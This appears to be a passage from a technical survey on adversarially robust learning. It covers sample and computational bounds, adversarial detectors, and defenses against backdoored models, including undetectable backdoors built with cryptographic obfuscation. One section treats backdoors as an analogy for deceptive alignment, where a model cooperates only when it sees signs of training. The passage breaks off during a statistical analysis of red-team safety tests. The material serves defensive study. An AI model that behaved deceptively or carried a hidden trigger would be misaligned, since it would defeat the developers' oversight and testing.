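A learner is proper if it must return a model from the class it started with, and improper if it may return any model. For ordinary accuracy this makes little difference, because every class with finite VC dimension has a proper learner. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets.

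Their proof uses 3m inputs with separate perturbation sets, and we can take the correct label of every input to be 1. Each classifier in the class is vulnerable on exactly m of these inputs. In the perturbation set of each vulnerable input, it returns the wrong label at a single point, where no other classifier is wrong. The data come from only 2m of the inputs, so the one classifier whose vulnerable inputs are the other m has a robust loss of 0.

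A learner who has seen m examples can't tell which of the unseen inputs occur in the data. Whichever classifier it picks, on average at least half of the m vulnerable inputs are among the 2m that occur, so the expected robust loss is at least 25 percent. The full class contains such a construction for every m, so no number of examples is enough.

An improper learner can take a majority vote of any three of these classifiers. No two of them are wrong at the same point, so the majority is always right, but the vote isn't a member of the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper learner succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension and every type of perturbation set. The number of examples is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension, according to Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023).

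Ashtiani and colleagues show two ways to make proper learning possible again. One is to choose a class whose margin regions also have finite VC dimension. The other is to collect unlabeled data, which works if some classifier in the class has a robust loss of 0. In the construction above with m = 1,000, only 2,000 distinct inputs occur, and a sample of about 9,200 unlabeled inputs misses only 1 percent of them. If the learner picks a classifier that is vulnerable only at the missed inputs, that classifier has a robust loss of about 1 percent. The number of unlabeled inputs needed grows with m, but the learner needs no further labels.

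### Labels and counterexamples near the data

Learning can be much harder under the exact-in-the-ball version of robustness. Gourdeau and colleagues prove an exponential bound for AND-rules. In their hard case, the adversary can flip up to ρ bits of a random input, and the true rule requires 2ρ particular bits to have particular values. For ρ = 10, a random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying the rule.

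The learner can ask for the correct labels of inputs near its examples, but almost every label will be 0. Each 0 rules out only one of the 2^20 possible rules on a given set of 20 bits. By the theorem, robust learning takes at least 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) extra labels, or 1,024 and 512 here. With only that many examples and labels, more than 99 percent of the rules remain possible.

A learner could return 0 for every input and be wrong about one time in a million. But a random input has a 59 percent chance of being within ten flips of satisfying the rule, so this model's exact robust loss is 59 percent. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that every learner limited to these numbers has an expected loss of at least 5.9 percent. Their counting argument still holds after about 390,000 labels, so the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 4^ρ.

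Under the constant-in-the-ball version, the model that always returns 0 has a loss of one in a million, so the difficulty disappears. The exact version is also manageable against weaker adversaries. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* shows that a polynomial number of random examples is enough for AND-rules without negations when the adversary flips at most on the order of log n of the n bits and similar inputs have similar probabilities.

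A learner whose queries return a counterexample from a whole ball can still fail on some data distributions if the ball's radius is even slightly smaller than the adversary's. Suppose all the data are copies of the string of zeros, and the truth is either "the first 10 bits are all 1" or "the first 11 bits are all 1". The two rules agree on every string within nine flips of the zero string, so no number of queries with radius 9 can distinguish them. An adversary with ten flips can reach a string on which they disagree. Any such learner therefore has an expected exact loss of at least 1/2 when the truth is chosen at random from the two rules.

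With radius 10, a simple algorithm learns AND-rules under any data distribution. It starts with a rule that requires every bit to be both 1 and 0, then deletes each condition that a positive example or counterexample violates. Every counterexample deletes at least one of the 2n conditions, so with m training examples the algorithm makes at most m + 2n queries. For n = 100, each query covers the roughly 19 trillion strings within 10 bit flips of a training example. With 2,258 examples and 2,458 queries, the exact robust loss is at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

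### Learning from an attacker

For the constant version, the corresponding tool is a perfect attack. Given the current model and a labeled example, it either returns an input from the example's perturbation set that the model misclassifies or reports that none exists. A developer can use it to train a robust model with surprisingly few examples.

Suppose there are 2^20 candidate classifiers, at least one of which has a robust loss of 0. The developer uses a majority vote of the candidates as the model and attacks it on one new example after another. Whenever an attack succeeds, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong at the altered input, and the developer discards them. An attack can therefore succeed at most 20 times.

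The developer stops once a model correctly classifies 121 examples in a row under attack. A model with a robust loss above 5 percent has about a 0.2 percent chance of doing this, and there are at most 21 models, so the chance of accepting such a model is below 5 percent. The procedure uses at most 2,541 examples and as many attacks, regardless of the input dimension. But each vote may require running up to a million classifiers.

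The Littlestone dimension of the class is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner of this kind. Here it is at most 20. According to Gourdeau and colleagues, Montasser and colleagues proved in 2020 that the number of examples needs to grow only linearly with this dimension, and the number of attacks only quadratically.

Even thresholds on a line have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can keep halving the interval that contains the threshold. In the exact setting, Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this by assuming the adversary has limited precision. With thresholds between 0 and 1 and a precision of one millionth, the opponent can force only 18 mistakes.

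All this assumes that a perfect attack is available. Ashtiani and colleagues prove in Theorem 28 that if the attack takes few queries, robust learning also takes few examples. The theorem assumes that the attacker never misses a failure, queries only points inside the perturbation sets, and makes at most C queries per input on average. It also assumes that some classifier in the class has a robust loss of 0.

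The developer can run this attacker without a model. Whenever the attacker queries a point near a training example, the developer answers with the example's correct label, as the perfectly robust classifier would. This produces up to C additional labeled points per example. Any classifier in the class that labels all these points correctly would give the attacker the same answers, so the attacker would report no failures. Because the attacker always finds a failure if one exists, the classifier must be robust on every training example.

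Robust training then becomes ordinary training on a larger set of points. For half-planes and the diamond, the developer adds the diamond's four corners around each example, so 1,000 examples become 5,000 points. Any line that classifies those 5,000 points correctly is robust on the original 1,000.

The proof must also show that the classifier is robust on new inputs. It assumes that the class has a compression method, which selects a few of the labeled points and uses them to rebuild a classifier in the class that fits all the others. Each selected point can be specified by just a training example and a position in the attacker's list of queries. A classifier that depends on so few examples can't have memorized the rest, so its success on them is evidence that it will also succeed on new inputs. The number of examples needed is on the order of t·log² t, where t is the VC dimension divided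 by ε². For half-planes and ε = 0.05, that is about 60,000, ignoring constants.

The theorem also implies that if robust learning takes far more examples than this for a class with such a compression method, no attacker of this kind exists. The class that no proper learner can learn illustrates the connection. Each of its classifiers fails at points of its own, so an attacker would need an enormous number of queries to find them.

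Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the large number of examples required for robust learning may therefore matter less when attackers can make only a few queries. But the theorem rules out only attackers who find every failure. An attacker who needs only half the possible damage, as in Głuch and Urbanke's definition, might still succeed with few queries. Ashtiani and colleagues leave the question of imperfect attackers open.

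### Enough data but too much computation

A developer may have enough examples to determine a robust classifier without being able to find it in a reasonable time. Suppose there are 2^1000 candidates and one has a robust loss of 0. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so about 14,000 are enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every candidate with a robust loss above 5 percent. But the developer could not check all 2^1000 candidates one by one.

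Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, built a task for which a large family of algorithms can't do much better than such a search. These are statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through averages. In a statistical query, unlike a query to a model, the learner chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's population average to within τ. Most known learning algorithms fit this description, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.

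The standard example of a hard task for these algorithms is parity. Each random 100-bit string is labeled by whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. The labels for any two different subsets are uncorrelated, so a query's average can differ by more than τ from the value it would have if the labels were coin tosses for at most 1/(4τ²) subsets. With τ = 0.001, that is 250,000 out of 2^100. If the learner receives the coin-toss value every time, each answer rules out at most 250,000 subsets, so the learner needs more than 10^24 queries for even a 50 percent chance of finding the right one.

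Bubeck and colleagues apply the same principle to robust learning, using pairs of distributions that share many averages. In a simple example, one distribution takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. The other takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have the same mean, variance and third moment as a standard Gaussian, but every value of one is at least 0.73 away from every value of the other. Pairs with more values can match many more moments.

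For the two classes, Bubeck and colleagues use a slightly blurred pair of this kind placed along several hidden directions in d dimensions, with Gaussian noise in all the other directions. Someone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes even after an adversary moves the inputs by a fixed distance. The possible sets of hidden directions are almost perpendicular to each other, so each statistical query rules out only a tiny fraction of them.

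Finally, they add one more value to each input, 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. Ordinary learning is now easy because this value reveals the label. But an adversary who can change the value by more than ρ makes it useless, so the learner has to find the hidden directions. On the order of d examples are enough to determine them, but a statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d, even if the error τ is exponentially small.

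Algorithms outside this family can sometimes avoid such bounds. In the parity problem, each example gives a linear equation for the hidden subset. 110 examples are enough to determine the subset with 99.9 percent probability, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the only known exceptions involve linear equations over finite fields, and they believe no efficient algorithm can solve their own task.

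Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, then constructed a different task that is hard for every efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption, although a classifier exists that withstands changes about as large as the inputs themselves. A developer facing such a task can't avoid the bound by choosing another type of model, because the difficulty comes from the data. Whether natural data such as photographs have this property is a separate question, which the earlier paper calls the most important one for its thesis.

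Efficient robust learning is possible for some simpler tasks. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust Learning of Halfspaces under Log-concave Marginals*, consider Gaussian and similar inputs whose labels a half-space fits approximately. The standard method fits a polynomial to the labels, but the polynomial's sign may change very close to a large share of the inputs. Their algorithm restricts how the polynomial can vary and then smooths the result, so that the margin region at radius r has probability on the order of r + ε. Like the standard method, it runs in time about d^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but the exponent is about 100 when ε = 0.1.

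### Detectors that reject suspicious inputs

A defender can train a detector to reject altered inputs instead of making the classifier robust. Together, the classifier and detector return either a label or "reject". We call this system robust at an input x if it returns the correct label on x and never returns a wrong label within distance r of x. It may reject altered inputs. This seems easier than robust classification because the system doesn't have to recover the original label.

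Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed how to turn such a system into a classifier robust to changes of up to r/2. If the system accepts an input z, the new classifier returns the system's label. If the system rejects z, the new classifier searches all points within r/2 of z until it finds one that the system accepts, and returns that point's label.

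Suppose z is an altered version of x, at most r/2 away from it. The search always finds an accepted point, because it covers x itself. Every point in the search is within r of x, so the system never gives any of them a wrong label. The new classifier therefore returns the correct label of x.

The search can be extremely slow. For strings of 100 bits, a detector that withstands six bit flips gives a classifier that withstands three, but classifying one input may take 166,751 runs of the detector. For CIFAR-10 pictures and a detector that withstands changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, the search would cover 9^3,072 pictures.

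Tramèr also gives a reduction in the opposite direction. The defender starts with a classifier that is robust up to distance r/2 and rejects any input within r/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. If an adversary moves x to a point z within distance r, the halfway point is within r/2 of both. The classifier labels the halfway point correctly, so the new system either returns that label at z or rejects z. This reduction is also slow in general, because the defender has to check the whole ball around every input.

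Neither reduction uses additional training data, so lower bounds on the number of examples also apply to detectors. In Schmidt and colleagues' two-cloud problem, a detector for changes of size ε needs at least as many examples as a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, for which the lower bound is a quarter of the bound for ε. Lower bounds on computing time don't apply to detectors in the same way, because the search may take far longer than running the detector. An efficient detector could therefore exist for a task that has no efficient robust classifier.

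Researchers can also use the reduction to check claims about detectors. If a detector stops almost all attacks up to distance r, a classifier with similar accuracy under attacks up to r/2 must exist, even if it's too slow to use. If that accuracy would be far above what researchers have achieved with robust classifiers, the attacks used to test the detector were probably too weak.

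## Can a defender neutralise a hidden failure without finding it?

A backdoor does no harm until someone submits its trigger. If a model fails on one string out of 2^40, finding that string in advance takes about a trillion queries, but an attacker must submit it to exploit the failure. A defender who acts when the input arrives can therefore skip the search and decide only whether to trust the model's answer on that input. If the answer seems doubtful, the defender can flag the input or compute an answer another way.

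### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies flagging as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of functions that return 0 or 1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. After seeing x*, the attacker picks a second function f* from the class. This function must label x* differently from f but can disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and the defender has to tell which.

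The defender can read the full description of the function and draw random inputs with the function's labels for them. The attacker knows the defender's strategy. Christiano and colleagues chose this run-time setting because of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors constructed.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. Suppose all n-bit strings are equally likely and the classifiers are single-point, meaning each returns 1 at one string and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who could choose f after seeing x* would make f return 1 at x* and f* return 1 at some other random string. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then receive a single-point classifier and an unrelated random string, and could only guess which it had.

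In the actual game, the attacker has to fix f first. Unless x* is the string where f returns 1, the only classifier in the class that differs from f at x* is the one that returns 1 there. The defender can therefore flag every input classified as 1 and be wrong with probability 2^−n.

### Relearning the function from a small sample

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing time, the best strategy loses with probability on the order of dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The loss probability never exceeds 50 percent, the rate for random guessing. The defender therefore wins almost every game if and only if ε is far below 1/d.

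To see why the defender can't do better, take d = 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and let ε = 1/10,000. The attacker gives 999 of these inputs a probability of ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and labels them all at random. In about 10 percent of games, the trigger is one of the 999 rare inputs, and the attacker flips its label. The labeling is still random after the flip, so the defender can't tell whether the label was flipped and has to guess. The defender therefore loses half of those games, or about 5 percent of all games.

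The defender predicts the label of the input without looking at the model's answer. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts the label of a new random input from m − 1 labeled ones, with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender applies it to a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs. A sample this small has at least an 80 percent chance of missing every input on which f and f* differ. The sample's labels then match f's, so the prediction for x* is probably f's label, which differs from the one f* returns. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the model's answer.

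For a VC dimension d of 10 and ε = 1/100,000, the proof guarantees the defender at least a 99.8 percent chance of winning with 2,000 predictions, each based on 20,000 inputs. One decision therefore requires 40 million labeled inputs, although the model itself supplies the labels. In general, the proof limits the chance of losing to about 15dε. With a VC dimension of one million, keeping this limit below 1 percent requires ε to be under one in 1.5 billion.

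### Faster ways to flag a trigger

The prediction method takes exponential time, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace it. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can reach any desired error rate from random examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for any efficiently learnable class, a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired probability, provided ε is below a threshold that shrinks only polynomially. They call a class with such a defender efficiently defendable.

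The converse is false, since some classes of functions can be defended but not efficiently learned. One example is a class of 2^n functions whose values are all independent coin tosses. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f and the defender wins. But no efficient algorithm can learn these functions. The proof gives everyone access to a shared table of random values, because such functions have no short description. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker can choose a valid f*, because each function may treat one input as a special case. The defender can identify that input by reading the function's description.

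Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and returns a label when it reaches a leaf. A uniformly random string reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k. The defender flags an input if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

Suppose every tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender flags inputs that reach depth 20 or more. A random input to the original tree goes that deep with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or 0.1 percent. Let x* reach depth a in the original tree and depth b in the altered one. Together the two trees check at most a + b bits of x*, and they disagree on every string that shares those bits. Such strings make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all strings, so if ε is 2^−40, about one in a trillion, then a + b must be at least 40. When a is below 20, as it almost always is,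 b is above 20 and the defender flags x*.

This takes one run of the tree and no examples, but ε must be much smaller than relearning with unlimited time would require. Christiano and colleagues call the defence mechanistic because it uses the way the model computes its answer. Similar defences may be hard to find for other models. In a Boolean formula, for instance, a defender who looks for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor at a single input, but whose gates each receive every combination with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs.

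### Obfuscated circuits

No efficient defence exists for general programs under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem covers polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation, and assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites a circuit without changing the function it computes, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size was the original. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from well-studied assumptions in 2021.

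The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to compute random-looking bits. After seeing x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right bit for every string except x*. The right bit for x* looks random to anyone who has only this key. The altered function f* is an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the wrong bit for x*.

A third obfuscated circuit, with the punctured key and the right bit for x*, computes the same function as f, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. This circuit differs from f* only in the stored bit, and a defender who could tell whether that bit is right could also predict the coin toss. An efficient defender therefore wins barely more than half the time, even though f* differs from f on only one string out of 2^n. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the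 VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with n.

Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. The analogy is imperfect because nobody draws the trigger at random. The inputs on which the model misbehaves depend on its architecture and training data, so the theorem that protects the defender doesn't apply directly. Relearning might also reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process caused it. However, the developer can examine the whole training process, and in the circuit example a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger.

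### Correcting a linear function

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses both the model and the input. The defender computes an answer from the model's outputs on other, random inputs, using prior knowledge about the form of the true labels, without trying to decide whether the attacker's input is a trigger. The technique goes back to 1990 work by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld on programs that correct their own errors.

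Suppose an input x is a list of n whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and the correct answer is

h(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ,

with all arithmetic modulo p, so that only the remainder after division by p counts. The model f is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, and the attacker has chosen which ones. To answer x, the defender draws a random input u, queries f at u and at x + u, and computes f(x + u) − f(u). If both answers are right, the result is h(x + u) − h(u) = h(x).

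The random input u is uniform, and so is x + u, because adding a fixed x modulo p only reshuffles the possible inputs. Each query therefore gets a wrong answer with probability ε, whichever x the attacker submits, and at least one of the two does with probability at most 2ε. The defender repeats the procedure s times with fresh values of u and returns the most common result. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that half or more of the results are wrong is at most

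exp(−2s·(1/2 − 2ε)²).

For ε = 0.1, 77 repetitions bring the probability of a wrong answer below one in a million. This takes 154 queries per answer, regardless of n and p. Even if the original model is wrong on every input the attacker cares about, the corrected answer is almost certainly right on each of them. The method assumes that the true function is linear and that ε is below 1/4. The defender can check the second condition by estimating the model's error rate from labeled inputs.

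Randomized smoothing also uses random queries, but they are all close to x. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the model can corrupt the whole neighborhood of a chosen input without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy. Self-correction spreads its queries over the entire distribution, so to defeat it the attacker would have to make the model noticeably inaccurate.

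In Christiano and colleagues' game, an attacker limited to linear functions modulo p would have no legal move for small ε, because two different linear functions disagree on at least 1 − 1/p of inputs. Here the attacker can supply any function, linear or not, that is accurate on most inputs.

### Real numbers, polynomials and parities

Random shifts don't work for real-valued inputs from a bounded region, because there is no wrap-around. Shifted inputs may fall outside the region or land mostly in a part the attacker has corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw a uniformly random point in the region and then a second point on the line from x through the first. They choose the second point so that, taken alone, it is also uniform in the region. The defender queries the model at both points, draws a straight line through the two answers and extends it to x. Repeating this and taking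 the median removes the effect of occasional wrong answers.

The second point can't be uniform along the line. If the region is a ball of radius 1 around x in n dimensions, only a fraction rⁿ of its volume is within distance r of x, so both points usually lie near the far end. They are then much closer to each other than to x, and extending the line to x magnifies small errors by a factor on the order of n. For n = 100, guaranteeing answers within 1 of the truth requires a model that is within 0.0005 of it on most inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n samples.

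If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method limits the growth in error to about n^0.9. It also prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer up or down, whereas in the basic method the attacker can control where the answer falls within the permitted error.

Polynomials of degree k need k + 1 points on each line. The number of queries per answer grows only in proportion to k, but errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)^k. For n = 100 and k = 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring constants, so the model would have to be accurate to nine or more decimal places for the answer to be useful. Learning such a polynomial from scratch instead takes a number of samples that grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

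Goldwasser and colleagues also repair whole models for some functions on bit strings. Every function on bit strings is a weighted sum of parities, each over some set of positions, and their method works when no non-zero weight is smaller than a threshold τ. The defender queries the model to find which parities have non-zero weights, then estimates those weights from fresh labeled data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker's choice of model has almost no influence on the result.

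The repair requires a model that is wrong on at most about 1 in 9,200 inputs for decision trees of depth 4, and at most about 1 in 38 million for depth 10. It still takes polynomial time for trees whose depth is the logarithm of n. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning such functions from random examples alone.

### Repairing a score one query at a time

A local filter is another way to use a function without trusting it. The filter looks up values of a score f and returns values of a repaired score g. A Lipschitz filter on d-bit strings must ensure that flipping one bit changes g by at most 1, and that g equals f if f already had this property.

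A simple formula satisfies both conditions. For each x, let g(x) be the minimum, over all strings y, of f(y) plus the number of bits in which x and y differ. Computing this takes 2^d lookups. Awasthi and colleagues proved that every local Lipschitz filter needs a number of lookups exponential in d, even if the values it returns may have significant error.

*Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* avoids this bound by restricting scores to the range from 0 to r. With r = 4, a string y that differs from x in four or more bits can't lower the score of x, so the simple formula needs only the strings within three flips of x. For d = 100, that is 166,751 lookups, as many as an exhaustive search for failures within three flips.

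The simple formula can also change far more values than necessary. Suppose f is 4 everywhere except at one string, where it is 0. Correcting that value would make f Lipschitz, but the formula lowers the scores of the 166,750 strings around it. The paper's filters change at most twice as many values as necessary, with high probability, and take about d^O(r) lookups. The paper also proves that any filter needs at least (d/r)^Ω(r) lookups in the worst case, even if it is allowed to fail a quarter of the time. The number of lookups needed is therefore polynomial in d when r is fixed, but exponential when r grows in proportion to d.

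Filters can also protect personal data from an untrusted program. Suppose a data holder runs a client's program on medical records and adds random noise to the result. The client says that one person's record can change the result by at most 1, so noise of about 10 is enough to hide any individual. But the program returns 100 if a particular person has an illness and 0 otherwise, and noise of about 10 can't hide that difference. If the data holder runs the program through a filter first, one record can change the result by at most 1, whether or not the client lied. The paper extends this protection to programs with any range by combining bounded-range filters with a noisy binary search. The running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

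### Flagging an input or answering it

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether flagging attacks is harder than answering them correctly. In their setting, an honest trainer draws K samples and gives the attacker a model f. The attacker may submit any input, however unlike ordinary data. In detection, the defender succeeds if it flags the input or f's answer is correct. In mitigation, the defender may give a different answer, and succeeds if it flags the input or that answer is correct. In both cases, the defender may flag only a small share of ordinary inputs, and all parties have limited computing time.

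For classification, a defender can detect attacks exactly when it can mitigate them. A defender with a detector mitigates by returning f's answer together with the flag. If it instead has a way to mitigate, it can compare the new label with f's label and flag any disagreement. Since each input has only one correct label, f must be wrong if it disagrees with a correct answer. If f and the new labels are each wrong on 1 percent of ordinary inputs, the comparison flags at most 2 percent of them. This comparison takes little extra computing time, unlike Tramèr's reduction between detectors and robust classifiers.

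The comparison doesn't work for generative tasks, where many outputs can be correct. Two good models will often give different answers to the same question, so the defender would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Every input in this task has a level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + ⌊√k⌋ or higher. Each sample provides an unforgeable digital signature, and reaching level k requires about k samples. The attacker starts with a low-level input and repeatedly feeds f's answers back into f. For K = 1,000,000, about 2,000 rounds are enough to pass level K, where a model trained on K samples eventually fails.

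Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted, so the attacker can encrypt the difficult input without making it stand out. The detector then can't determine the input's level, which it could otherwise flag as high, or check whether f's answer is valid. The mitigator doesn't need to do either, because fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The mitigator can therefore use fresh samples to advance the encrypted input by the required √k levels.

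The mitigator needs only about √K samples, or 1,000 in the example, ignoring constants. Detection remains impossible even if the detector can draw any polynomial number of samples and the attacker can draw only a constant number. The proof assumes secure versions of identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, signatures that nobody can forge or vary, and short proofs that anyone can check but that reveal only that the statement is true. The task is artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that detectors such as prompt filters must fail on ordinary text.

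### When other inputs provide no information

Self-correction can't work for every possible labeling. Suppose the correct label of each n-bit string is an independent coin toss. Even if the model is perfect, a query reveals only one string's label, so it is about as useful as a random labeled example. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in this case a defender who uses k samples and q queries could train a new model to the same accuracy without the suspect model, using on the order of k + q samples.

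Knowing the form of the function isn't always enough either. Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that a defender whose method must work for every input distribution can't in general do better than retraining, up to constant factors. Their methods for linear functions and polynomials assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known convex region, and their method for parities assumes uniformly random bit strings.

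A defender who can't find the failure therefore needs other information about the right answer. When relearning works, a small sample determines most of the other labels because the VC dimension is low compared with 1/ε. Self-correction uses an equation that links the answer at x to answers at other inputs, and a filter enforces a limit on how quickly the score can change. The decision-tree defence needs no other inputs, but it uses a known relation between the depth of a leaf and how many inputs reach it. Goldwasser and colleagues don't know of a general condition on the data that is necessary and sufficient for removing backdoors in this way.

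## What do the bounds say about safety tests of language models?

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens, so nobody can test them all. There is also no natural perturbation set, because someone who wants a harmful answer can rephrase the request in any way. Testers therefore usually estimate how often a given test procedure draws a harmful reply.

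The same prompt can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next, because most services choose tokens partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they instead sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent got at least one harmful reply. Another model judged the replies. At this scale, even a judge that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless replies would raise at least one false alarm for 63 percent of requests.

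### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, compares two hypotheses about a model. Under the riskier one, a fraction p_u of test prompts produce harm, and under the safer one a smaller fraction p_s do. The model passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p_u)^n in the first case and (1 − p_s)^n in the second. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of the riskier hypothesis by the likelihood ratio

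Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model passes all of them, and the safer model fails half as often as the riskier one. If the riskier rate is 1 percent, Λ is 0.073, and a tester who began with even odds should now assign a 6.8 percent probability to the model being the riskier one. If the riskier rate is 0.1 percent, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 43.5 percent.

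| Riskier harm rate | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts that halve the odds | Clean prompts that cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The more harm an unsafe model could do, the lower the odds that it is unsafe should be before release. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the model only once those odds are below 1 to 100.

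Kaur assumes a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts. If none of them causes a failure, the odds of the riskier rate halve only if that rate is at least ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 72,000). Kaur argues that for lower rates, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The boundary depends on the assumptions. It drops to about 1 in 144,000 if the safer model never fails. Testing with ten million prompts lowers it a hundredfold. For comparison, Angell and colleagues drew more than three million replies from each of their models, although from only 313 different prompts. The formula therefore gives what a test of a given size can establish, and the choice of size is an economic question.

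Kaur also calculates that, if the riskier model's failure rate is 1 percent, a clean AdvBench result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply. But both results favour the safer model at that rate, because we would expect about five failures from the riskier one. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the riskier model only when that model's failure rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent. One reproducible failure also proves that the tested model can produce the harm, whatever its failure rate.

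### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites. Seven of them have at least 299 items, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching a model with a harm rate of 1 percent. The same chance of catching a model with a rate of 0.1 percent requires 2,995 items, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model with that lower rate has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts and a 73 percent chance of passing all 313 prompts of another suite, StrongREJECT.

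Comparing two models takes more prompts than testing one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that drop is between 15 and 59 percent.

Kaur assumed the harm rates, so the audit is a calculation about the number of items. Two of the suites aren't designed to provoke harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that reveal excessive refusals, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur's more telling finding is that nine public documents about leading models contained only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

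### Prompts that resemble each other

All these figures hold only for independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain many variants of one template. Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25, and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4 and leaves the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts.

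Kaur warns that this correction is rough, and here it overstates the loss. A model with a harm rate of 1 percent would pass 520 independent prompts with probability 0.5 percent, and 153 independent prompts with probability 21 percent. The beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends instead, allows for different harm rates in different families and gives about 7.6 percent. Both corrected probabilities are above the 5 percent standard that the suite seemed to meet easily.

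Independent prompts also aren't necessarily representative. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users, and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. But ordinary messages are a poor guide to what attackers send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

### Why a better procedure can beat a larger benchmark

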